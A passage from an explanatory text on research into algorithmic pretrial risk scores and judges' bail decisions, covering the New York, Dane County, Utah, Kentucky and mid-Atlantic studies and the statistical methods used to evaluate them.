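| From Baker's 90, by removing the 20 the algorithm ranks riskiest | 9 |

The algorithm does better than both strict judges, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done. But removing people at random would also have beaten Clark, because Baker had already jailed some of the riskiest people. Contraction therefore tests the combined decisions of the lenient judge and the algorithm. It also can't test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

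*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and develops a more formal approach that treats the assignment of judges as an instrument, which is something that affects who is released but is unrelated to how risky the defendants are. Both approaches need judges who differ in leniency and cases that are assigned to them more or less at random.

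### Half a million New York cases

Kleinberg and colleagues used records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge made a release decision. They set aside 203,338 of these cases for a later check and used the rest, about 555,000, to build and test their model. The model predicted outcomes from age, the current charge and the criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. Judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear.

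In the main New York results, "crime" means failure to appear in court, the only risk that state law lets judges consider. The reduction in crime of up to 24.8 percent in the paper's summary is therefore a reduction in missed court dates, not in offences such as robbery.

Judges released more than 90 percent of the people whom the model rated safest. They disagreed with it most about the riskiest people, releasing 48.5 percent of those in the top 1 percent of predicted risk. The model predicted that 62.6 percent of those released would miss court, and 56.3 percent did. The judges may have known something useful about a few of these people, since the actual rate was about six points below the prediction, but the group as a whole was about as risky as predicted.

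A judge who considers jail a very serious harm might knowingly accept a 56 percent risk of a missed court date, so releasing these defendants wasn't necessarily a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked at which additional defendants stricter judges jail. They divided judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did and merely tolerated less risk, all its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest came from all levels of predicted risk, including very low ones.

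The researchers then used contraction to check whether the stricter judges had seen dangers that the model missed. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 more people per 100 than the most lenient fifth, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9 percent. Using the model's ranking to choose the same number of extra people would have reduced them by 20.1 percent. With that ranking, jailing 2.8 more people per 100 would have been enough to match the judges' 9.9 percent reduction. Averaged over the four stricter fifths, using the model would have required slightly less than half as many extra detentions to prevent the same number of missed court dates.

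### Re-ranking everyone

Contraction only simulates jailing more people. The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants by risk and the court jails the riskiest first. Judges had actually detained some of the people released under this policy, so they had no outcomes, and the researchers assigned them the failure rate of released defendants with similar records.

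| Per 100 defendants | Judges | Model, same number jailed | Model, same number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 26.4 | 26.4 | 15.4 |
| Released and failed to appear | 11.3 | 8.5 | 11.3 |

The middle column shows a 24.7 percent reduction in failures to appear, and the last shows a 42 percent reduction in the number of people jailed. A court could not achieve both reductions in full. The model also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so a few poor judges do not account for the result.

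Logistic regression, the older method behind the PSA's points, also outperformed the judges, but the machine learning model's gains were 25 percent larger. The two methods differed most over the people at greatest risk. Of the cases that either method placed in its riskiest 1 percent, only 31 percent were on both lists. The comparison is stronger evidence for complex models than most, perhaps because the researchers had so many cases.

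In the simulation, ranking people by their risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1 percent, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 percent, with the same number of people in jail. People likely to miss court were often likely to be rearrested too. A model trained to predict those three violent crimes would have cut rearrests for them by 57.3 percent, from an already low 1.4 percent to 0.6 percent, while still doing better than the judges on missed court dates.

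To see whether New York was unusual, Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation with 151,461 felony cases from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of those counties let judges consider public safety, so the researchers counted either a missed court date or a rearrest as misconduct. The model could have reduced misconduct by 18.8 percent with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by 24.5 percent with the same amount of misconduct. These gains are smaller than those in New York, and also less certain because the national data did not identify judges. The researchers therefore could not use contraction and had to assume that jailed people resemble released people with similar records.

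### A model of the judges themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what judges would decide. It learned which recorded facts made judges more likely to jail someone, but was given no data on who later missed court. If judges gain a lot from what they see and hear in the courtroom, the model should do worse than they do, because it lacks that information.

A model that imitated judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the second fifth jailed 6.6 more people per 100 and reduced failures by 9.9 percent. Jailing the same number of extra people according to the imitation's ranking would have reduced failures by 13.4 percent. Overall, the imitation achieved roughly half the gain of the model that predicted defendants' behaviour.

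A model of Judge Davis's decisions would choose better than Davis, who ranked people as well as Allen but was harsh on some days and lenient on others. The model would learn the ranking without the daily swings. Averaging many judges could have a similar effect, since one judge's quirks would cancel out another's. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by building separate models of individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each, and these models also outperformed actual judges.

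They conclude that judges give too much weight to unrecorded facts that mostly add noise. This is the best evidence so far on whether courtroom impressions help, because it comes from real hearings rather than an experiment. But it covers only the average effect of all unrecorded information. Some of that information, such as a credible report of a threat, could still be valuable, even if judges lose more by reading too much into a defendant's manner. A judge who released people out of sympathy would also appear noisy in this test, without having misjudged anyone's risk.

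### Are the judges' cases alike?

Comparing lenient and strict judges is fair only if they see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within those groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary systematically with how lenient the judge was.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied the same court system and made similar checks. New York judges rotate through scheduled shifts, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. Rambachan found no sign of uneven assignment overall, but the test failed for young Black defendants. The estimated differences were small, and checks on many subgroups will sometimes fail by chance. The checks cover only recorded facts, but the rotating schedule makes large unrecorded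 differences unlikely.

Lenient judges could also be unusually good at spotting hidden danger. Contraction's success would then be partly due to their skill, as it was partly due to Baker's in the invented example. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then using it to predict failures among people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had a special skill, the people released by stricter judges should have failed more often than predicted, but on average they did not.

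If stricter judges were using their extra detentions to remove people with hidden warning signs, the defendants they released should have failed less often than predicted, but they did not. This suggests that private information does little to improve judges' choices. It isn't conclusive, because greater skill among lenient judges and more careful selection by strict ones could cancel each other out.

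The re-ranking results need a further assumption about the people whom even lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues tried the worst case, in which all of them would have missed court. The simulated reduction in failures then fell from about 25 percent to about 14 percent, or 58.3 percent of its original size, and the reduction in the number jailed fell from 42 percent to about 19 percent. Gains remain because most of the original benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are known. If the cases were alike, the missing outcomes therefore cast more doubt on the size of the gain than on its existence.

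### Judges with other aims

Even if every outcome were known, a model could appear to beat a judge because the judge had goals besides preventing the outcome the model predicts. Suppose Nina has a 30 percent risk of missing court and Oscar has a 20 percent risk. A judge releases Nina, who looks after two small children, and jails Oscar. This would be a mistake if only missed court dates mattered, but the judge may have ranked their risks correctly and decided that jailing Nina would do more harm. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias.

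The researchers tested several such aims and constraints. New York judges might have been trying to prevent new crimes despite the law, but the model's ranking would have reduced rearrests too. Judges might also have wanted to avoid jailing Black and Hispanic defendants disproportionately. When the researchers kept those groups' share of the jailed no higher than their share of all defendants, the model still reduced failures to appear by 23 percent. A full jail might have forced judges to release risky people, but limiting the model to the judges' release rate in each three-month period made little difference.

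Misjudged bail amounts do not explain why judges released some of the riskiest people. Judges could also have meant to hold these people and set bail too low by mistake, but among people released without having to pay, the riskiest 1 percent failed to appear 59.2 percent of the time.

The data contained nothing about family or employment, so Kleinberg and colleagues could not test directly whether judges weighed concerns such as Nina's children. They used instead a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which 8 of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on predicted misconduct. Those judges moved closer to the guidelines, which they take as a sign that the judges' earlier decisions had not achieved their aims. That inference is weak, because judges may also follow guidelines out of deference or to protect themselves from blame.

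Rambachan asks whether any plausible set of aims could justify a judge's decisions. The original comparison pools judges and treats them as having the same aims for every defendant and equally good private information. Rambachan examines judges one at a time, lets their aims and information differ, and allows that a judge may be more reluctant to jail some groups than others, for example young people.

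Suppose Judge Evans jails people whose risk is above some cut-off and judges risk correctly on average. Then the average risk of any released group is at most the cut-off, and that of any jailed group is at least the cut-off. The test is therefore whether any released group is riskier on average than a jailed group. If one is, Evans must be ranking people wrongly.

We can't observe how many jailed defendants would have missed court, but we can calculate an upper limit from lenient judges' results. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants of the same race and age group whose records suggest fairly low risk, and 9 of those released miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court, the total could not exceed 19. A stricter judge, Evans, releases 70 of a similar 100, and 6 miss court. So at most 13 of the 30 people Evans jailed, or 43 percent, would have missed court.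 If half of the people Evans releases from the same race and age group with worse records miss court, Evans has released a riskier group than the one in jail. No private information could justify this, and neither could special leniency towards a race or age group, because both groups are of the same race and age group.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, 243,118 in total. The table shows how many of them failed it under different assumptions about their aims, after correcting for the chance of false positives when testing many judges.

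| Facts that may affect how willing a judge is to jail someone | Judges who failed, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Race | 6 |
| Race and age | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 |

The often-quoted finding that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes comes from the lowest of these counts, 5 out of 25. The figure is a minimum because the test detects only errors too large to fit any explanation it allows, so the other judges may have made smaller ones. But it covers only the busiest 25 of the 265 judges in the sample, and less experienced judges might do better or worse.

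The judges who failed the test underestimated the difference in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Their largest errors all involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and the test detected no errors in the middle. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges treat many high-risk defendants as if they were low-risk.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) found that at least 64 percent of the 25 judges failed the test when either a missed court date or a rearrest counted as misconduct. But a judge who obeyed New York's law and considered only flight risk could fail this version without misjudging anyone. When the test treated missed court dates, nonviolent rearrests and violent rearrests as separate concerns, the minimum was again 20 percent.

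Any such test requires assumptions about judges' aims. Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact may affect a judge's willingness to jail someone, the judge's decisions can always be explained without any mistake. The published test assumes, for example, that no judge thinks it unfair to jail people for old missed court dates even though those dates predict new ones. Rambachan and Ludwig also acknowledge that unrecorded family circumstances could distort the test's results if they made a defendant both more likely to miss court and harder to justify jailing. Nina, who may miss a hearing because she has no one to look after her children, is such a case. Cases like hers could explain away the results only if there were many of them, concentrated among people with the worst records.

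### A gain on paper

Replacing judges looks less favourable in Rambachan's simulations than in the re-ranking figures. Rambachan scores each policy by combining missed court dates with needless detentions, and makes the least favourable assumption about people whose outcomes are unknown. For judges who had failed the test, using an algorithm only for the safest and riskiest defendants never made the score worse and improved it by up to 20 percent. Letting the algorithm decide every case could worsen the score by as much as 25 percent, depending on how heavily needless detention counted. This may be because judges have useful private information about defendants in the middle of the risk range.

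All these simulations assume that courts follow the algorithm completely. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the real effects could be smaller if judges overruled it badly or larger if they overruled it well, and that only trials of the algorithm could show which. A related method can test judges' overrides of a score already in use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that an algorithm can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice. Judges may ignore correct warnings and accept wrong ones.

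The New York model, built from hundreds of thousands of local cases, was also more flexible than the point scales courts use. The judges it outperformed already had a six-item risk checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. Kleinberg and colleagues found the checklist only modestly accurate, and judges seemed to give it little weight. Their results therefore can't show how much a court would gain from adopting the PSA.

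The law also limits the gains, because a simulated court can jail anyone the model ranks as risky, while New York judges now have to release people facing most charges, whatever the forecast. The data end in 2013, six years before the state passed its bail reform, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that judges may decide differently under the new rules. The simulated reductions in rearrests also include every arrest avoided during detention, so they do not show whether detention reduces crime overall.

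## What happens when judges are shown a score

A score can affect release or crime only by changing what a judge orders. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing where a score may have done this. The prosecutor's office asked for a $300 cash bond, and the public defender asked for a signature bond, which requires no payment up front. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered the signature bond, in line with the PSA. Nobody can know what the commissioner would have ordered without the score, but a randomized trial can show how often a score changes decisions.

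### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and both lawyers received the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. In the other half, nobody in the courtroom had them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, describes the hope that judges would assess risk better and so make better decisions.

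The score did change decisions. These are the orders for people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6.

| Order | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

The commissioner was stricter with these people when the score was available, mostly by asking for small sums. People with low scores tended to get more lenient orders.

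Showing judges a score did not measurably change crime. Griffin and colleagues found a new crime before the case ended in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it. They also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Interim data from the trial help explain why. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of its cases. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail.

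| PSA recommendation | Cash bail, score withheld | Cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

When the commissioner saw the score, decisions matched the recommendation in about 76 percent of cases, up from 70 percent without it. Some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, so the score changed who got cash bail, but the total number hardly changed. The score could therefore have reduced crime only if the people newly given cash bail were more dangerous than those newly spared it, and if cash bail prevented some of their crimes.

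Griffin and colleagues doubt that either condition held. They suspect that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County and that the choice of bail had little effect on what people did afterwards. A third possibility is that the commissioner learned little from the score. The prosecutor's file already contained the charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates, which make up most of the PSA's inputs.

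The interim analysis leaves out repeat arrests because, as *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) explains, a person enters the trial a second time only after another arrest, and that arrest may depend on the first decision. Suppose the commissioner releases a man because of his score, and police arrest him again a month later. His second case would not exist if the score had been withheld. The people arrested a second time may therefore differ between the two groups in the trial, even though random assignment made the groups comparable at the first arrest.

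### The commissioner, the score and the two together

The commissioner could have made more or fewer mistakes even if crime stayed the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues count both false negatives (here, signature bonds for people who then commit a new crime) and false positives (cash bail for people who would have committed none on a signature bond). Random assignment lets them calculate whether false positives became more or less common, although nobody can tell which individual decisions were false positives.

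Here is an invented trial with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 130 | 115 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 620 | 635 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

With the score, 15 fewer people commit a crime after getting a signature bond. Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. The judge gave signature bonds to 15 more of these people when the score was available, so 15 fewer of them must have been given cash bail. Mistakes therefore fell by 30 in total, which we can work out without knowing how many of the 250 would have offended.

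The calculation requires that the score affect people's conduct only through the choice between cash bail and a signature bond. That may not be quite true in Dane County, because the commissioner could also order drug tests or regular check-ins, which Ben-Michael and colleagues left out of the analysis. If the score led to more check-ins for people on signature bonds, and the check-ins prevented crimes, the method would wrongly attribute the reduction in crime to better choices about bail.

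In the real data, the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent one.

No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone, but researchers can still use the records to put a limit on how well that could have worked. When the score was withheld, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show what those people did. The commissioner required cash from another 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done on one. If, for example, 30 percent of the 195 committed a new crime, about 137 did not, and following the PSA would have imposed cash bail on those 137 needlessly. Even if none of the 89 would have committed a new crime, following the PSA would have spared only those 89 people,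 and the number of needless cash bails would still have risen by 48.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that decisions based on the score alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioner did. For violent crime, such decisions would also have included more mistakes overall.

The result reflects Dane County's local table more than how well the PSA ranks people. The table recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of people, while the commissioner required it of about 25 percent. With the same scores, a table with a higher cut-off would have led to fewer needless cash bails. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm outperformed New York's judges, but they compared the two at equal jailing rates, so the findings do not conflict.

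The comparison also depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the data favour the commissioner over the score alone if one needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime by someone on a signature bond. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63 times. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is better. Many people would consider a needless cash bail far less than a third as bad as a violent crime, and for them the question stays open. The score alone did not come out ahead at any value the researchers tried.

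The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It, too, imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioner and made more mistakes overall. They tested only one prompt and one model, which newer models have since overtaken. The prompt told the model to require cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining a threshold, so its harshness may partly reflect the cut-off it used.

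Finally, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the cases where showing the score would help most. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Compared with never showing the score, this rule would prevent about one mistake per 100 decisions.

### The Utah trial

In Utah, the researchers assigned groups by defendant rather than by case, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. There was no hearing, so lawyers could not bring up the score in argument. Imai and colleagues report 9,855 cases and restrict their analysis to first arrests.

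Judges in Utah were much harsher than the PSA recommended. When they weren't shown the score, they set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of all cases and followed that recommendation in 13.3 percent. They therefore set cash bail for 52.7 ÷ (52.7 + 13.3), or about 80 percent, of the people the PSA recommended for release. When they were shown the score, they set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1 percent of all cases and followed it in 18.0 percent, so the rate was about 72 percent.

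| PSA recommendation | Cash bail, score withheld | Cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 80% | 72% |
| Anything stricter | 85% | 84% |
| All cases | 82% | 76% |

Judges without the score treated the two groups almost alike, which suggests that they either saw little of the record behind the recommendation or gave it little weight. Seeing the score made judges more lenient towards the people it recommended for release, but it changed the order for only about one in ten of those who would otherwise have faced cash bail.

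Judges who saw the score agreed with the recommendation about six percentage points more often, much as in Dane County. This time the changes were mostly away from cash bail, and about five more people in every 100 avoided it. When the published rates for each type of case are combined, about 17 percent of people had a new crime within two years if the judge saw the score, compared with about 16 percent if the judge did not. A rough calculation puts the plausible range for this difference between 0.6 fewer and 2.3 more people per 100, so the trial shows that release increased but leaves it uncertain whether crime did too.

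Among people whom both the judge and the PSA favoured releasing, 9.8 percent had a new crime when the judge did not see the score and 11.8 percent when the judge did. This difference does not mean that the score made anyone more dangerous. Judges who saw it released more people, including some they would otherwise have held on cash bail, so the two released groups are not alike. Only the full, randomly assigned groups can be compared fairly.

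Imai and colleagues find that the case for showing the Utah judges the score is stronger the more harm cash bail does. The framework they use also accounts for whether bail would have prevented the crime.

The same research programme planned similar trials elsewhere, including Polk and Linn counties in Iowa. In 2024 Griffin and colleagues were still investigating whether their explanations for Dane County held in other places, and promised to report combined results.

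### Kentucky's recommendation

A court that introduces the PSA usually gives judges a risk score and a recommendation at the same time, so neither trial can separate their effects. In Kentucky, however, judges received risk scores from 1976 but no recommendations with them until June 2011.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in use that spring, which had 12 questions worth up to 24 points in total. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a history of missing court (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) had 13 points, the top of the "moderate" range. One more point, for an earlier felony conviction, would have made him "high" risk. Judges saw the category but not the number of points.

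Ninety percent of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those. In June 2011 the legislature passed a law that recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, while the forecasts stayed the same.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the cut-off between 13 and 14 points to measure the recommendation's effect. Comparing the two scores after the law is not enough, because judges also reacted to the labels "moderate" and "high". Albright therefore subtracted the gap that existed before the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the law judges released 24 percent of people with 13 points without money bail, and 20 percent of those with 14. After the law, the rates are 32 and 20 percent. The gap has grown from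 4 to 12 percentage points, so the recommendation added 8 percentage points, an increase of a third on the original 24 percent.

Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 50 percent, a figure that still circulates.

The Kentucky data show that a recommendation can affect judges' decisions without telling them anything new about risk, since these judges already had the risk category. The data are weaker evidence of why. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would personally bear for a mistake, because a judge who releases someone in line with the law can share the blame with the legislature if that person commits a crime. This fits the idea that judges detain people partly out of fear of blame. But judges may simply have felt bound to respect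 the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept a default than to override it.

Releases without money bail rose by a large proportion from a low starting point, but most judges still ignored the advice to grant them. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen to 100 percent if judges had always followed the recommendation. The rise may have been small partly because some people spared money bail would have paid it anyway.

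Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law found that even that increase did not last, and release fell back as judges returned to their old habits. Albright notes that Stevenson compared trends before and after the law, which cannot fully separate its effect from other changes in the courts over the same years. But the decline suggests that short evaluations can mislead, since a study that stopped after six months could have reported a success.

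In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright also found that the recommendation benefited white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that racial gaps in detention shrink as judges follow release recommendations more often. The two results are compatible because people with the same score would get the same decision if every judge followed the recommendations equally, but a gap can widen when the judges who follow them mostly see white defendants.

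Anwar and colleagues also report that judges who usually followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, with no difference in recidivism. They conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without affecting public safety. But the judges chose how far to follow the advice, and the area a judge represented helped to predict that choice, so the two groups' defendants may have differed too. A trial in which randomly chosen judges were encouraged to follow the advice would be a better test.

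### Small effects and large samples

Griffin and colleagues wrote that in Dane County the score "simply had no effect" on outcomes, which is a stronger claim than a null result can support. Judging from the interim figures, the full trial had about 4,700 cases. With half in each group, the margin of error on the one-point difference in new crime is about 2.5 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5. A large benefit is very unlikely, but the trial can't rule out one fewer person arrested in every 100, which a busy court might well value.

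The trial had little chance of detecting an effect of realistic size because the score changed few decisions. If the score changed the judge's order in 6 of every 100 cases, and the new order prevented an arrest in one of every ten of those, the share of cases with a new arrest would fall by 0.6 percentage points. Researchers would need nearly 90,000 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop.

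The trial tested what happened when one county offered this score, with this table, to a commissioner who remained free to ignore it. The absence of any large benefit is useful to know for a county deciding whether to buy the same package. But a null result does not show that the forecasts were worthless, or that a court would gain nothing from following them more closely. The trial also found no significant harm, which is relevant to the fear that scores would put many more people in jail.

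### When the trial itself changes the judge

The calculations above assume that showing the score in one case does not affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025) challenge this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They point out that the Dane County trial had only one judge, who saw the score for even-numbered cases and not for odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may find it awkward to use a score that is available in only half the cases.

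In one model, a judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60 percent, a trial that shows the score in half of cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation if the court used the score for everyone. In another model, a judge can act on only so many high-risk warnings and pays less attention as they accumulate. The trial would then overstate the effect of full adoption, because it shows the judge only half the warnings. In a third model, the judge loses trust in the score after seeing its mistakes.

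Seeing scores in some cases can also influence decisions in cases without them. Suppose the commissioner notices that a pending charge adds three points and starts treating pending charges more seriously in every hearing. The score has then changed decisions in both groups, but the trial measures only the difference between them, so it might show no effect.

Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate how different trial designs could change the measured effect. Their simulation shows that the problem is possible, but not that the commissioner behaved in any of these ways. The rise of nearly six points in agreement rules out the most extreme version, in which the commissioner ignored the score altogether, but full use of the score might still have changed more decisions. The same objection applies to the Utah trial, whose judges also saw the score for only some defendants.

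A better design would vary how often each judge sees a score, with some judges always seeing it and some never seeing it. The Philadelphia experiment of 1981 came close to this by giving guidelines to 8 of 16 judges. But judges differ so much in leniency that a trial with only a handful in each group produces very imprecise results, and a county with one commissioner cannot run such a trial.

Dane County moved to full use of the score four years before the final report found no benefit. According to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019), the score would be available for all defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The pandemic disrupted the courts within about two months, so any later change in bail decisions could be due to that rather than to the commissioner relying more on the score once it was always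 available.

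## When judges override the recommendation

Even in a court that uses the score in every case, the judge can decide against the recommendation, which is called an override. A harsh override jails a defendant who was recommended for release, and a lenient override frees one who was recommended for detention.

Judges may override the recommendation for two reasons. A judge may accept the score's ranking of defendants by risk but tolerate less risk than the officials who drew up the local table of recommendations, and so jail a few more of the highest-ranked defendants. Or the judge may think the score is wrong about a particular defendant. Researchers can use data on arrests and missed court dates to test whether a judge's forecasts improve on the score, but not to decide how much risk a judge should tolerate.

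### Comparing at the judge's own release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, isolated the second reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 of every 100 arrested people would commit misconduct, meaning they would miss court or be arrested again, if a court released them all. Under the local table's recommendations, the court would release the 90 people with the lowest scores, and 12 of them (13.3 percent) would commit misconduct. Judge Foster releases only 80 people, and 10 of them (12.5 percent) commit misconduct. Foster's rate is lower because Foster releases fewer people, since the 80 people with the lowest scores would also include 10 who commit misconduct. Foster therefore predicts misconduct no better than the score does, but tolerates less risk.

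Judges Grant and Hayes also release 80 people each.

| Who chooses the 80 people to release | People with misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 10 | 12.5% |
| Judge Foster | 10 | 12.5% |
| Judge Grant | 8 | 10% |
| Judge Hayes | 14 | 17.5% |
| A lottery | About 13 | 16% |

Grant's overrides improve on the score. Hayes would have done better to follow it, or even to draw names from a hat.

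Real data lack outcomes for jailed people, so Angelova and colleagues estimated them from the results of more lenient judges. Their findings depend heavily on this estimate. When they instead assumed the best or the worst possible outcome for everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own risk score, which, like the PSA, rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest separately, each from 1 to 6. Only a 6 for new arrests led to a recommendation to detain. Judges usually decided before the hearing, using a printed report that gave the scores, the facts behind them and a few other details, such as whether the defendant was homeless.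 They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The margin of error is about 12 points either way on the 90 percent and about 28 points on the 69 percent, so the evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance.

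Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released had misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone. Together, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have had misconduct if released, which would, oddly, make them safer than the people the judges let go. The estimate is imprecise enough that the jailed defendants may have been somewhat riskier. The researchers point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate per person released. It would still have raised the number of people with misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 of every 100 arrested.

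A judge could look like a bad forecaster because of different priorities, such as caring much more about violence than about missed court dates. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests, and 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. At least 74 percent did worse in every group of defendants they checked by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. They did not check separately for defendants with small children, whom a judge might release despite knowing the risk.

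### What the better judges did

Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and given the margin of error the true number could be close to zero. The differences between judges seem real, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. But the researchers could not reliably tell which judges were in the 10 percent. Their "high-skill" group includes every judge with more than about a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm, so some judges in it probably did not beat it.

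This group overrode recommendations about as often as the other judges did and gave similar weight to the facts that go into the score. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group, but this could be chance, because the researchers tested many traits on few judges.

The two groups differed more in how they used facts outside the score. The weaker judges were harder on people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose report listed a warning sign, such as a threat to someone in the community, although those signs did predict misconduct. After a hearing for a defendant who was on release when arrested for a killing or another very serious violent crime, the weaker judges'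 release rate in other cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the event revealed almost nothing about the people who came next.

Better forecasting may be only part of the explanation. The better judges set cash bail about 10 percentage points less often and ordered supervision about 13 points more often. They also imposed more drug and alcohol conditions. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, these judges would have better results even with the same forecasts as other judges.

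### How often judges override

New York City judges override recommendations to release far more often than the judges in that study did. Goh and colleagues compared judges' orders from 2021 to 2023 with the recommendations of the city's Release Assessment.

| Charge | Score recommended release on recognizance | Judges followed that recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
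| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

Judges granted release on recognizance in only 39 percent of violent felony cases even when the person had a perfect score of 25, though an earlier validation had found that 96 percent of people with that score attended every court date. When the advice was against such release, judges were much more likely to follow it, and did so in 96 percent of violent felony cases.

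When the score recommended release on recognizance for someone accused of a violent felony, judges instead ordered supervised release, which does not involve jail, in 29 percent of cases, and bail or remand in 41 percent. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed the recommendation 72 percent of the time in the Bronx but about 40 percent of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

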